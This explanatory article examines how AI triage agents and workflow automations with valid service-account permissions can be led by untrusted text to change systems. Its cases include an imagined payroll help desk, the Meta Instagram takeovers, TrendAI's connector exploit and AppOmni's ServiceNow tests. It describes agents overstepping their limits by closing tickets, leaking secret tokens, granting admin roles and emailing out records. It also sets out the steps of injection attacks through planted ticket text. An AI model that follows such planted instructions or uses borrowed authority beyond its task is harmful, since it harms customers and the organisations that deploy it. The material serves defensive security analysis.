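# How AI workflow automations can be led to change systems through authorised API calls

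## How an AI workflow turns text into a change in another system

An AI workflow automation is a process that starts with an event, such as a new support ticket, an email or a monitoring alert. A large language model (a program that reads and generates text) then decides or fills in some of the later steps. Companies connect these automations to help desks, monitoring systems and administrative tools, where the model's output closes tickets, sets priorities, edits records and changes settings. Each of these actions is a state change, meaning a lasting change in a connected system. Someone who can only write text, such as a customer filing a ticket, can sometimes steer these changes without exploiting a software flaw or stealing a password.

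An imaginary company sells payroll software and runs a public help desk, where anyone can file a ticket through a web form or by email. A triage agent that runs on a language model reads each new ticket and sets its priority, from 1 (an outage, for which the system pages the on-call engineer) to 4 (not urgent). The agent can also close tickets as duplicates and edit routing rules, which determine which team's queue receives each kind of ticket. The company lets the agent edit these rules so that nobody has to move tickets by hand after each reorganisation. This power differs from the other two because a single edit changes the handling of every later ticket of that kind.

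Most of these changes are routine. *ASTRA* (2026), a paper on an automated system for resolving tickets, cites earlier work in which language models triage incidents, route tickets and merge related reports. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic, lists issuing refunds and updating tickets as typical customer support actions.

### From a ticket to a changed record

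The chain begins when a customer submits the web form. The ticketing system stores the text as ticket 4812, and the new ticket triggers a run of the automation. An outsider needs no special access to get this far. In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied automations on GitHub Actions, which runs jobs for software projects, and n8n, which links business applications. In their study, an outsider can open an issue, submit a form, send an email or update a record in a connected service. In some set-ups that input starts the run, while in others a member of staff starts it and the model then reads what the outsider left earlier.

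Next, the automation gathers the text that the model will read, called its context. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions, which here explain what each priority means and when two tickets count as duplicates. The tool schemas come next. A tool is an operation that the developer's software can carry out at the model's request, and a tool schema is a formal description of its name, its purpose and the values it takes. The schema for the priority tool requires a ticket number and one of four priorities. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Function calling*, explains that the service inserts these descriptions into the system message, so the model reads them as text. The ticket comes last, perhaps with a few similar open tickets so that the model can look for duplicates.

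Suppose ticket 4812 reads as follows:

> The export button on the reports page has been giving an error since this morning. I can still copy the figures by hand, so it's not a disaster, but I need the file by Friday.

The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its values. In OpenAI's format, with the values unpacked to make them easier to read, it would look like this:

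```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "name": "set_priority",
  "arguments": { "ticket_id": 4812, "priority": 3 }
}
```

At this point the ticket has not changed. The model has produced a few lines of text and has no connection of its own to the ticketing system. OpenAI describes the process in five steps. The developer's application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs code with the values from that call, sends the result back to the model, and receives either a final reply or further calls. The code runs entirely on the developer's side, where a component called the dispatcher reads the name "set_priority", finds the function of that name and runs it with the values 4812 and 3. Whether the dispatcher checks anything first depends on the developer, or on the defaults of any framework the developer uses.

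The function then sends a request to the ticketing system's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that other programs can make to that system. The API rejects requests without proof of identity, so the dispatcher attaches a credential, a secret string that ties the request to an account. In this case it is a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person and has its own permissions. The triage agent's service account is allowed to change priorities, close tickets and edit routing rules, because the agent's job requires all three. The ticketing system verifies the credential, confirms that the account has permission to set priorities, and writes a 3 into the priority field of ticket 4812.

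Both of those checks concern the account. The request that reaches the ticketing system contains a ticket number, a priority and a valid credential. It does not include the customer's remark about Friday or any record of how the model got from that remark to the number 3.

The same arrangement is used well beyond help desks. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes an execution layer that passes the model's request to a local function, a web service or a cloud platform. It calls the agent a non-human identity, one with credentials and permissions but no independent intent. Fendley and colleagues note that automations inherit triggers, identities, permissions and credentials from the platform that hosts them, so a developer who adds a model to an existing process may give it permissions that somebody chose for another purpose.

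A tool schema limits the calls a model can make, but only partly. OpenAI recommends strict mode, which makes calls conform to the schema. In this mode, the triage agent cannot request priority 9 or omit the ticket number. It can still request priority 4 for a ticket that reports an outage, because the schema permits 4.

### Fixed workflows and agents

How much an outsider's text can influence depends on whether the developer's code or the model decides the steps. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which code sets the steps and uses the model at fixed points, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and chooses its tools. In one of its examples of a workflow, the model classifies each customer query as a general question, a refund request or a technical problem, and code sends the query to the matching process.

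The payroll company could have built its triage that way. The model would read the ticket and return a number, the code would write that number into the priority field of the ticket that started the run, and the run would end. Customers would still influence the number, since an alarming description might get a 1 and a bland one a 4. But no wording could make the run close someone else's ticket or edit a routing rule, because the code would use the model's answer only to set that one field.

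The agent leaves more decisions to the model. By default, according to OpenAI, the model decides whether to call a tool, which one, and how many times, and one response can contain several calls. The dispatcher adds each result to the context and the model runs again. This matters for security, Muruaga explains, because nobody fixes the sequence of calls in advance. The sequence emerges as the model works through a context that includes untrusted text, meaning any text from a person without authority over the task. The wording of a ticket can therefore affect which operation comes next, which record it acts on and what values it carries. Older tickets can also influence the calls, because the triage agent reads them when it looks for duplicates, and other members of the public wrote them.

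Many designs fall between these two. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values that the program already has. The payroll company's program has the number of the ticket that started the run, so it could supply 4812 and leave the model to fill in only the priority. The agent would still choose which tools to call, but the priority tool could change only that ticket.

Researchers in IT operations, where the incoming text includes tickets, logs and written procedures, tend to describe a system's freedom to act as a matter of degree. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in network and IT operations, sorts systems into levels of autonomy. Each level specifies which tools may read, which may write, and which checks nobody can bypass. At the lowest level, an assistant only retrieves and summarises.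 Systems in the middle recommend queries and procedures. Higher ones draft configuration changes and run safety checks, and at the top a controller keeps submitting changes and verifying the results. The survey also separates proposing a change from executing it, so a system may draft an edit that it has no permission to apply.

Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong evidence for systems that read and diagnose, and much less complete evidence for those that change configurations or run in a closed loop. The payroll company's agent can also change configurations, because it has tools that write and an edit to a routing rule is a configuration change, though its changes seem modest compared with reconfiguring a network.

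### Instructions and data in one stream

A human clerk who reads a ticket telling staff to close another customer's complaint will recognise that the demand comes from a member of the public and has no special authority. A language model has a much weaker basis for that judgement.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model receives the system prompt, the user's messages, retrieved documents and its own earlier reasoning as one continuous stream of tokens, the fragments of words in which models process text. Tags, which are themselves part of the stream, divide it into ranked roles such as system, user and tool output. A system prompt outranks a user's message, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role it assigned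 to a passage. They found that the style of the text affected the assigned role more than the tag did. Text written like a user's message registered as user text even when it was tagged as tool output.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model can follow stray instructions because it only predicts the next token from the text so far, and nothing in this operation distinguishes instructions from data. Developers can lower the chance of this by training the model to favour the system prompt or by labelling outside content, but the underlying mechanism still lacks the distinction. David C thinks it very possible that no complete fix will ever exist. The article recommends viewing the model as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate power that someone without that power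 can manipulate into using it.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in content that a model will read while doing someone else's task. It is called "indirect" because the attacker doesn't type the instructions straight into the model's own input box. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to judge whether a CV meets a job's requirements, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate's only access to the system is through sending in a CV. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, lists web pages, documents, emails and tickets among the places where such instructions can appear.

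Tickets are hard to police because the description field accepts free text and the triage agent has to read all of it. Honest customers also use that field to make requests, such as asking the help desk to treat a ticket as urgent, merge it with yesterday's, or send it to the billing team. The agent should give such requests some weight, so a blanket rule to ignore anything that resembles an instruction would make it worse at its job. The company needs the agent to treat a customer's wishes as information about the ticket, never as authority over the help desk. It can't reliably enforce this inside the model, because the model receives the company's instructions and the ticket text in a single stream.

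### How widely companies use such automations

In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said their organisations were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Help desks and monitoring systems are usually part of IT.

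Figures from the platforms point the same way but are harder to interpret. ServiceNow (2026), which sells help-desk software to large organisations, reported in October that its customers' use of agentic AI in production had grown more than 13-fold in a year, though it may have started from a small base. Salesforce (2026), which makes customer-management software, counted 15.2 billion "agentic work units" to date in its results for the quarter to the end of October, including 7.2 billion in that quarter. According to Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?*, a processed prompt or a completed chain of reasoning counts as a unit just as a tool call does, so the number of changed records must be smaller, by an unknown amount. The latest total also includes two products, Fin and Qualified, that were not counted before.

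Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines actions more directly, using a sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers of its public API. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and customer service for a few percent at most. Some 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model made these classifications, and the data cover a single provider in late 2025 and early 2026. Sampling by call also inflates the share of coding, because one coding task can take many calls. Triage of customer service requests was still among the most autonomous uses. Lowering a ticket's priority would presumably count as reversible under this scheme, although someone would have to notice the change to reverse it.

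IT departments seem more hesitant to let AI act alone than you would expect from the sales figures. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) reports on a survey in which 90% of companies wanted to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, but automation covered only 19% of their IT operations at the time. In the same survey, 77% of respondents said their organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without human approval, and 51% said they lacked enough oversight of how their AI agents perform.

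## Misuse of valid permissions and how it differs from a software exploit

Suppose a stranger files ticket 4815 with the payroll company, and its wording leads the triage agent to close ticket 4790, in which another customer reports that salaries have not gone out. The model returns a correctly formed tool call, and the dispatcher sends it on with the service account's credential. That account has permission to close tickets, so the ticketing system closes 4790. The software has worked as designed, but somebody with no authority to close the ticket has caused another customer's urgent report to be removed from the queue.

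This is a misuse of valid permissions, which has five elements:

1. The tool call is well formed, so the receiving system can carry it out.
2. The credential is valid, and the program using it is the one the company issued it to.
3. The account has permission for the operation.
4. Nobody entitled to ask for the change asked for it, either directly or through standing instructions.
5. Untrusted text led the automation to make the change.

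The definition includes standing instructions because employees do not request each change individually. When the agent gave ticket 4812 a priority of 3, it was following the company's standing instruction to rank every new ticket, and it used the customer's remarks only as information. The company has also told the agent to close duplicates, but ticket 4790 was not a duplicate, and the person who wrote ticket 4815 had no right to decide what happened to ticket 4790.

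False reports are harder to classify. If a customer invents an outage, the agent may give it a 1, as the company told it to do for outages. This falls outside the definition because the agent acted on false facts, not false authority, but an engineer may still be woken to deal with it.

### Code injection, stolen credentials and broken access control

In a code injection attack, a program runs data as commands. If the ticketing system built its database commands by pasting in whatever customers typed, a customer could type characters that end the data and start a new command. This is called SQL injection, after the language that many databases use. Developers prevent it by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately. That would not have stopped ticket 4790 from being closed, because the ticketing system received a valid request to close it, with no hidden command.

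An attacker with stolen credentials sends requests under someone else's identity. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens (digital keys that let one program act in another) to get into more than 700 organisations through Salesloft Drift, a product that links an AI chat agent to services such as Salesforce. Kolhe (2026) notes in *AI Security* that the tokens dated from months earlier. The attackers used the tokens directly, so they did not need to manipulate the AI agent. A company can stop this kind of attack by cancelling the tokens. At the payroll company, there is no intruder whose access can be cancelled, because only the company's own agent uses the credential.

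Broken access control means that a system fails to enforce its own rules about who may do what. For instance, a help desk might let a customer close someone else's ticket by changing the ticket number in a web address. The developers would fix this by adding the missing check. For ticket 4790, the check was present and worked correctly, because the agent's account is allowed to close tickets. But nothing in the system checked whether the author of ticket 4815 was allowed to close them.

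### The confused deputy

The idea of a confused deputy is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a "nearly true" incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run. They could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also stored statistics on its own use in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for the directory, and the compiler destroyed the billing information.

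Hardy finds a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to name such files. It could not refuse everything in SYSX either, because that name did not exist when programmers wrote the code, and some customers might have legitimate access to the directory. Blocking only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to extend the block whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when written, and according to Hardy it became wrong when Tymshare granted the licence.

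Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own licence, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare first added a way for programs to choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

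The triage agent is in much the same position as the compiler. Whoever wrote ticket 4815 supplies the number 4790, and the service account supplies the permission. But Tymshare's customer could only choose where the compiler wrote its output, whereas someone who writes a ticket may also influence which operation the agent performs. The compiler's programmers could also keep the customer's file name separate from the compiler's own, while a language model receives all its input in one stream. For this reason, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in an article for the NCSC, the UK's cyber security centre.

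### A formal test of who may ask

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats security as a relation between an action and its context. An instruction to delete a file can be routine cleanup or sabotage, depending on who gave it and what the agent was supposed to be doing. The paper proposes four properties that every action must satisfy and illustrates them with a cooking assistant that finds recipes and orders ingredients.

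- **Task alignment** means that the agent's actions as a whole serve an objective that the user may set. The assistant breaks it if it goes to order ingredients and ends up buying a skillet.
- **Action alignment** applies to each action separately. An assistant that reads its user's medical records in order to suggest a recipe is still working on the recipe, but that step does not belong to the job.
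- **Source authorisation** means that the agent takes its instructions only from authenticated sources, such as the logged-in user.
- **Data isolation** means that information flows only where permissions allow. The assistant breaks it by mentioning one user's grocery budget to another.

The payroll company's triage agent would break task alignment if it began reorganising the routing rules while ranking a ticket. Closing ticket 4790, which is not a duplicate, breaks action alignment. It also breaks source authorisation, because the instruction came from a member of the public. If the agent had a tool for replying to customers, quoting one customer's ticket to another would break data isolation.

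Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection by two conditions: an unauthenticated source gave the instruction, and the resulting action does not serve the authorised objective. The second condition is needed because some instructions from outsiders help with the task. For example, a user who asks for a recipe wants the assistant to follow a website's instruction to bake something at 350°F. Similarly, the customer's remark about needing a file by Friday was not an injection, because it helped the agent rank the ticket.

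One weakness of the formula that combines the four properties is that its source condition can never fail on its own. That condition accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source as long as the action serves the objective, and a separate condition already requires every action to serve the objective. Siu and colleagues give an example that they think should fail, in which an assistant obeys a recipe page that specifies which of the user's payment methods to use. Paying serves the order, so the source condition is satisfied, even though the website had no authority to choose the payment method.

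The same difficulty arises at a help desk, where an outsider's request can look a lot like ordinary triage. If the author of ticket 4815 plausibly describes ticket 4790 as a duplicate, someone reviewing the closure might well agree that it served the agent's task. The remaining question is whether that author had any right to affect ticket 4790, and for this the framework has a more useful tool, the permission graph. This is a set R of pairs, in which (a, b) means that a may access or influence b. A confused deputy attack occurs when

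(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

The user has no permission for the target, but the agent does. Siu and colleagues use the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee cannot open the personnel database, but the agent uses its own permissions to read it and answer. At the payroll company, the person who wrote ticket 4815 has no permission for ticket 4790 or the routing rules, while the triage agent has permission for both.

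The condition needs some adjusting to fit a help desk. Siu and colleagues define it for an authenticated user who starts the task, but people email the payroll company without logging in, and an arriving ticket starts the run. Their framework assumes one agent acts for one authenticated user, and they acknowledge that it does not fully cover agents acting for several people with different rights. The condition still works if "user" means the person whose text led to the action. The graph is also coarse, because an edge does not specify an operation. Customers may add details to their own tickets, but that does not entitle them to a priority of 1, and a single edge cannot express the difference.

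A larger obstacle is that the test requires facts that are hard to obtain, namely which parts of the context acted as instructions, where each part came from and whether the action served the objective. Siu and colleagues call the functions that would supply these facts oracles, because they describe ideal knowledge and not working software. They regard identifying which parts acted as instructions as an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. A passage may also push the model towards an action without fully causing it. Siu and colleagues found that the attacks documented in 87 papers each broke at least one of the four properties, but they do not claim to have proved that no other properties are needed.

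### Workflow identity hijacking

An outsider can exploit the gap between their own permissions and the agent's in two ways. The first is to plant text that redirects the model. For example, a ticket can contain an instruction that appears to come from the help desk's staff, and the model abandons its task to follow it. The second is to send an ordinary request, which the model handles correctly but the automation fulfils with authority that the requester lacks.

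Fixing a workflow's steps in advance does not prevent this misuse of borrowed authority if one of those steps already does something the requester has no right to ask for.

Noma Labs, the research group at Noma Security, named this problem "workflow identity hijacking" in a post on 9 September 2026. IT Brew's *What is workflow identity hijacking?* gives the example of an attacker who writes to an organisation's public support address and asks for information from the finance director's most recent email. The automation finds the information and sends it back.

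Rankiteo's *Noma Labs*, a summary of press coverage, describes the process step by step. A request arrives from outside, and a language model interprets it. The workflow then searches internal systems, such as the director's mailbox, using the workflow creator's long-lived keys or tokens, and returns the result to the sender. The sender's identity is not passed between steps with the request, so the mailbox processes the request as if it came from the creator.

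Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma Labs, told IT Brew that the task runs as normal without detecting that an attacker, rather than the developer, is running it. Levi distinguishes this from prompt injection, which changes how a model follows instructions. Here the request is valid, and the problem is whose authority the workflow uses to fulfil it. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust says in *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss* (Alger, 2026) that the model cannot distinguish a chief financial officer from an anonymous attacker if both send the same sentence, because it was never meant to handle authorisation.

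Noma found and reported the risk in Google Workflows, and says Google has confirmed a fix. The finance director example involves an information leak, but the same design could just as easily let an attacker change a system. If the payroll company built a workflow that updated bank details whenever a customer emailed a request, anyone who knew a customer's name could redirect that customer's payments.

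Google described some relevant protections two weeks before Noma's post, though it isn't clear that they are the fix. Quinney (2026), in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*, explains that automations in Studio, Google's tool for building them, no longer need all of their owner's permissions. Each gets its own identity with a subset of those permissions, so one that sends email cannot open files in Google Drive. That would do little to protect the finance director, because an automation with access to Gmail can still reach the whole mailbox. Another protection looks more promising. Administrators can require the owner's approval before an automation exposes sensitive data to someone outside the organisation, which would stop the reply if the director read the request carefully.

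### Can the workflow check the sender?

Levi suggests having the workflow's first task check who sent the email and drop it if it came from outside the organisation. How much this helps depends on what performs the check. Levi phrases it as a polite request to the task, which suggests that a language model would do the checking. The model would then judge the sender from text that the sender largely controls, including the display name, the signature and perhaps a forwarded conversation that seems to involve the finance director. Using a model for this check would also fit poorly with Levi's advice in the same article that model guardrails should never become the authorisation layer.

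Ordinary code is a better choice, since it can compare the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) with the organisation's own and end the run if they differ. However, the sender's software fills in the "From" line of an email, so an attacker can put any address there. The receiving mail server can check whether the domain's owner authorised the message, and the code should use the result of that check as well as the address.

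Even then, the check is only as reliable as the process that gives people accounts. ThreatDown's *Google Workspace flaw allowed cybercriminals to impersonate domains* describes how attackers in 2024 bypassed email verification for new Google Workspace accounts and obtained accounts associated with other people's domains before Google fixed the flaw.

Even a perfect check of the sender's domain would not establish what the sender is allowed to request. A junior employee writes from the correct domain but may not be authorised to read the finance director's mail. The rule is also useless for the payroll company's help desk, where practically every legitimate ticket comes from outside. The company has to accept requests from strangers and decide what each of them may ask for, which requires the identity-based remedies examined in a later section.

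Some workflow products already record the two identities separately. Elastic's *Workflow authorization*, a documentation page for the company's workflow software, describes a "Triggered by" field for whoever started a run and a "Run as" field for the service account whose permissions it used. "Triggered by" can contain a user or another service account. A customer who only filled in a web form is neither, so the field would presumably name the software that received the form.

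### The Instagram takeovers

The most damaging documented case of misused permissions involves Meta's AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta announced that it was extending the assistant, which could reset passwords and do other account maintenance, to all accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that by the end of May, hackers were sharing videos that showed how to take over an Instagram account by asking the assistant to change the account's email address.

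The videos show a short exchange. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes an attacker who made their connection appear to come from near the target's home town, asked for a password reset, and then asked the assistant in a chat to link the target's account to a new email address. According to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*, the assistant sent a verification code to that address, the attacker typed the code into the chat, and a password reset button appeared. The code proved only that the attacker could read the attacker's own email. TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox shown in one video had received the code.

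Hackers took over the Obama White House account, which had been inactive since 2017, and the accounts of the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. They also took accounts with short usernames, which they could resell. Some owners told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human at Meta. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) dates the problem from 17 April to 31 May.

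Meta said in a filing with Maine's attorney general that 20,225 people were affected, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. This figure is an upper limit. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*, Meta counted accounts where someone had reset the password through the tool and then probably logged in with it, and in some cases that person may have been the rightful owner.

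Reports conflict on whether two-factor authentication protected accounts. This feature requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent by text message. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that intruders could log in only if the owner had not turned it on. The hackers who released one of the videos also said that their method failed against accounts that used it, according to KrebsOnSecurity. A correction to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) likewise states that attackers could trigger password resets on these accounts but could not take them over.

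Other outlets reported the opposite. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the attackers had bypassed two-factor authentication entirely. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that changing the email address let the attackers complete the second step. Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for examining apps, made the most specific claim in Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, reporting the loss of a secondary account that had two-factor authentication, after Meta announced it had solved the problem.

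Meta's version seems more likely for the method in the videos, because hackers advertising a technique have little reason to invent a limit on it. Owners of protected accounts may also have found their passwords changed and assumed that somebody had got in. That would not explain the loss of Wong's secondary account, so attackers may have had another method or the protection may sometimes have failed. The total of 20,225 cannot be used to check either version, because Meta excluded accounts with two-factor authentication.

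The case is also hard to classify. In the letter to Nebraska, Meta says the support tool "functioned as intended". It blames a bug in separate code that should have compared the address the requester gave with the one on file and refused the request if they differed. If so, the takeovers were a case of broken access control, because Meta's code failed to enforce its rule about who could receive a reset link. An ordinary web form connected to the same code would presumably have sent the same links.

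The Next Web blames the assistant for treating whoever was chatting as the account's owner, and argues that a human employee would have checked. An employee might not have, since attackers also talk support staff into handing over accounts, as Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told KrebsOnSecurity.

The two explanations are compatible. The attackers weren't authorised to change the accounts but Meta's system was, which makes this a confused deputy problem. It was also a conventional bug, because the system lacked a check that Meta had meant it to have. The published reports don't suggest that anyone had to override the assistant's instructions, since its job was to help people back into their accounts. Meta switched the tool off and planned to bring it back after repairing the check on email addresses, a fix that works however persuasive the person in the chat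 is.

### A read-only connector that could write

*Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, by the security company TrendAI, presents a case in which misuse of valid permissions and a software exploit depend on each other. A simulated software company stores support tickets in a PostgreSQL database. An agent reads the tickets and answers them in a comments table that customers can see. The agent's service account can also read a table of secret tokens and API keys in the same database. The agent reaches the database through a connector that is supposed to be read-only.

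The connector had a known bug. It ran each query inside a read-only transaction, in which the database refuses changes, but it allowed a query to contain several commands. One command could end the transaction, and the commands after it could then change the database. The connector's original version was retired in July 2025, and the monitoring company Datadog published the flaw that August. A packaged copy with more than 100,000 downloads stayed on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software, until TrendAI reported it in January 2026 and Docker removed it.

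TrendAI submitted a ticket with planted instructions, and the agent responded with two calls. It first read the secret tokens, a clear misuse of valid permissions, since its account was allowed to read that table. It then used the bug to write the tokens into the ticket's comments, where the attacker could collect them. This second call was a software exploit, because the connector should have refused it. TrendAI argues that nobody could have exploited the bug before AI agents, because no employee would type such a query by accident.

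That claim is a little odd, since the connector's purpose was to let language models query databases. The bug may also have mattered less than it seems. The agent's normal job included answering customers in the comments, so it presumably had, or would need, a permitted way to write there, and an attacker could have used that to get the tokens out. Closing the wrapper also does not give an account new permissions. The write succeeded because the service account already had permission to change the table, and the connector's promise was the only safeguard against such a change.

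### Mistakes that nobody prompted

Agents also take unauthorised actions without any encouragement. Siu and colleagues use the term task drift for an agent that widens its own task, as the assistant shopping for a skillet does. They use capability misuse for an agent that stays on its task but uses a permission it has no reason to use, as with the medical records. Tangermann mentions a possible real case, reported in *The Information*, in which an in-house agent at Meta exposed sensitive user data to unauthorised people in March 2026.

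Such a mistake can meet every part of the definition except the last, the involvement of an outsider. If the triage agent wrongly classifies ticket 4790 as a duplicate without outside influence, the call is still well formed, the credential is valid, the account has permission and nobody asked for that ticket to disappear. The customer who reported the unpaid salaries is no better off than after an attack, and some of the same precautions would help in both cases. But the distinction matters to an investigator, because an attacker can repeat a successful trick and aim it at the most valuable target, while mistakes occur more or less at random.

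This distinction is also hard to draw afterwards, because the ticketing system records the same closure either way. To work out whether something in ticket 4815 caused it, an investigator would have to tell which text acted as an instruction, which is still an unsolved problem. The answer is fairly easy if the ticket contains an obvious command, but there may be no way to know if it only describes a similar problem in suspiciously similar words.

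### Whether to call it a vulnerability

Vendors sometimes respond to such reports by saying that the product behaved as intended, as ServiceNow did when researchers showed that its agents would follow instructions planted in records. A function can work as intended even when nobody intended it to be used that way. A ticketing company intends its "close" function to close tickets, but that doesn't mean it intended a stranger to close another customer's complaint. Hardy could have said the same of the compiler, which was supposed to write its output wherever the customer asked.

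A problem labelled a "configuration issue" may only get a paragraph in the documentation, whereas one labelled a vulnerability normally gets an owner, a deadline for a fix and often a CVE number, a public identifier that helps companies track known flaws.

Those who call this a vulnerability can point out that an outsider can cause harm the system's owner never agreed to, and that a change to the system could prevent it. The NCSC itself writes of "confused deputy vulnerabilities". Google made a fix after Noma's report, which suggests it did not consider the behaviour acceptable. TrendAI locates the vulnerability in the architecture, not the model. It argues that newer models may refuse particular wordings, but the exposure remains as long as an agent reads text from attackers and has tools that reach important data.

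Bradley Smith, deputy chief information security officer at BeyondTrust, tells Alger that the exposure Noma found came from a design decision. The argument against calling it a "vulnerability" rests on this point. The customer usually decides which permissions the automation gets and which inbox feeds it, and a vendor cannot know who is entitled to ask for what inside another company, so the same product could be harmless at one firm and dangerous at another. Calling it a vulnerability also implies that a patch is coming. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* quotes David C, who considers the underlying problem more fundamental than classic vulnerabilities between clients and servers, so a company that waits for a patch may wait indefinitely.

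Several parties to this argument have a commercial interest in it. A vendor who calls the behaviour intended avoids the cost of a fix. Most of the specialists who tell Alger that identity and access are the real problem work for companies that sell identity and access products. That does not make them wrong, and their diagnosis closely matches the one in *The Confused Deputy*, although Hardy also worked for a company that was selling a relevant product, a capability-based operating system.

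It seems fair to call this a vulnerability of the deployed system, meaning the particular combination of an entry point, a model and a set of permissions. Who should repair it is a separate question. Meta owned the assistant, the recovery code and the accounts, so it could not pass the problem to anyone else. The payroll company shares responsibility with the vendor of its ticketing system. The vendor could offer narrower permissions, but the payroll company connected a public web form to an agent that could close any ticket and rewrite the routing rules.

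## Instructions planted in tickets and records

At the payroll company, each new ticket starts the triage agent, so an instruction hidden in one can take effect within seconds. It can also take effect much later, because business systems keep text for years. Suppose a customer types an instruction into the notes field of their own account. Three weeks later, a finance manager asks an AI assistant to summarise the accounts due for renewal. The assistant reads the notes and follows the instruction using the manager's permissions, which include changing customers' bank details.

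AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software, uses the term second-order prompt injection for a form of indirect prompt injection in which one person stores instructions and another person's automation reads them later. The name echoes second-order SQL injection, in which a program stores hostile text safely and, perhaps months later, pastes it into a database command.

As with the closing of ticket 4790, no access control compares the author's permissions with those the assistant uses. The same text might do nothing when a trainee opens the account but a lot of damage when an administrator does. The author can't choose who opens the account, but can leave the text there until someone with sufficient permissions opens it.

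### Agent discovery in ServiceNow

ServiceNow's Now Assist offers ready-made AI agents for help-desk work. In research published in November 2025, Aaron Costello, then chief of SaaS security research at AppOmni, made several of these agents available through a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One agent reads and summarises incident tickets so that staff can categorise them. Another, the record management agent, can read, create and edit tickets and other task records.

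The test went as follows:

1. Costello created a user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's.
2. As this user, he filed ticket INC0000002. Its description field contained an instruction to copy the description of INC0000001, which the user had no permission to open, into the new ticket.
3. The administrator asked the categorising agent to process INC0000002, and the agent took the planted text as part of its task.
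4. The categorising agent was built to read tickets, not edit them, so ServiceNow's software looked for an agent that could. A component called the AiA ReAct Engine passes tasks between agents, and another called the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one. Here that was the record management agent.
5. The restricted description ended up in INC0000002. The low-privileged user owned that ticket and could simply open it and read the text.

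In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

These actions succeeded because the agents used the permissions of the users who invoked them. This is the default, according to Chen, a ServiceNow employee who wrote a guide to the relevant settings, and it is usually a sensible precaution against confused deputies. If the low-privileged user had asked an agent for INC0000001 directly, ServiceNow would have refused because the agent would have had only that user's permissions. The precaution depends on the person who invokes the agent also being the source of its instructions, but in Costello's test the administrator invoked the agent and someone else wrote the instruction.

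Three default settings allowed the agents to work together:

- Both language models that customers could choose for chat, ServiceNow's own Now LLM and one from Azure OpenAI, supported agent discovery, the feature that lets one agent find another.
- ServiceNow automatically put agents published to the same channel into the same team, and agents in a team could call on each other.
- ServiceNow marked every agent as discoverable when a customer published it.

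None of these looks alarming on its own, but an administrator who publishes a harmless summarising agent and a powerful record-editing agent to the same channel has connected them, possibly without realising it. AppOmni recommends putting such agents in separate teams. It also notes that the attacks worked only when tools ran without a person's approval, and that ServiceNow's supervised mode would have required that approval.

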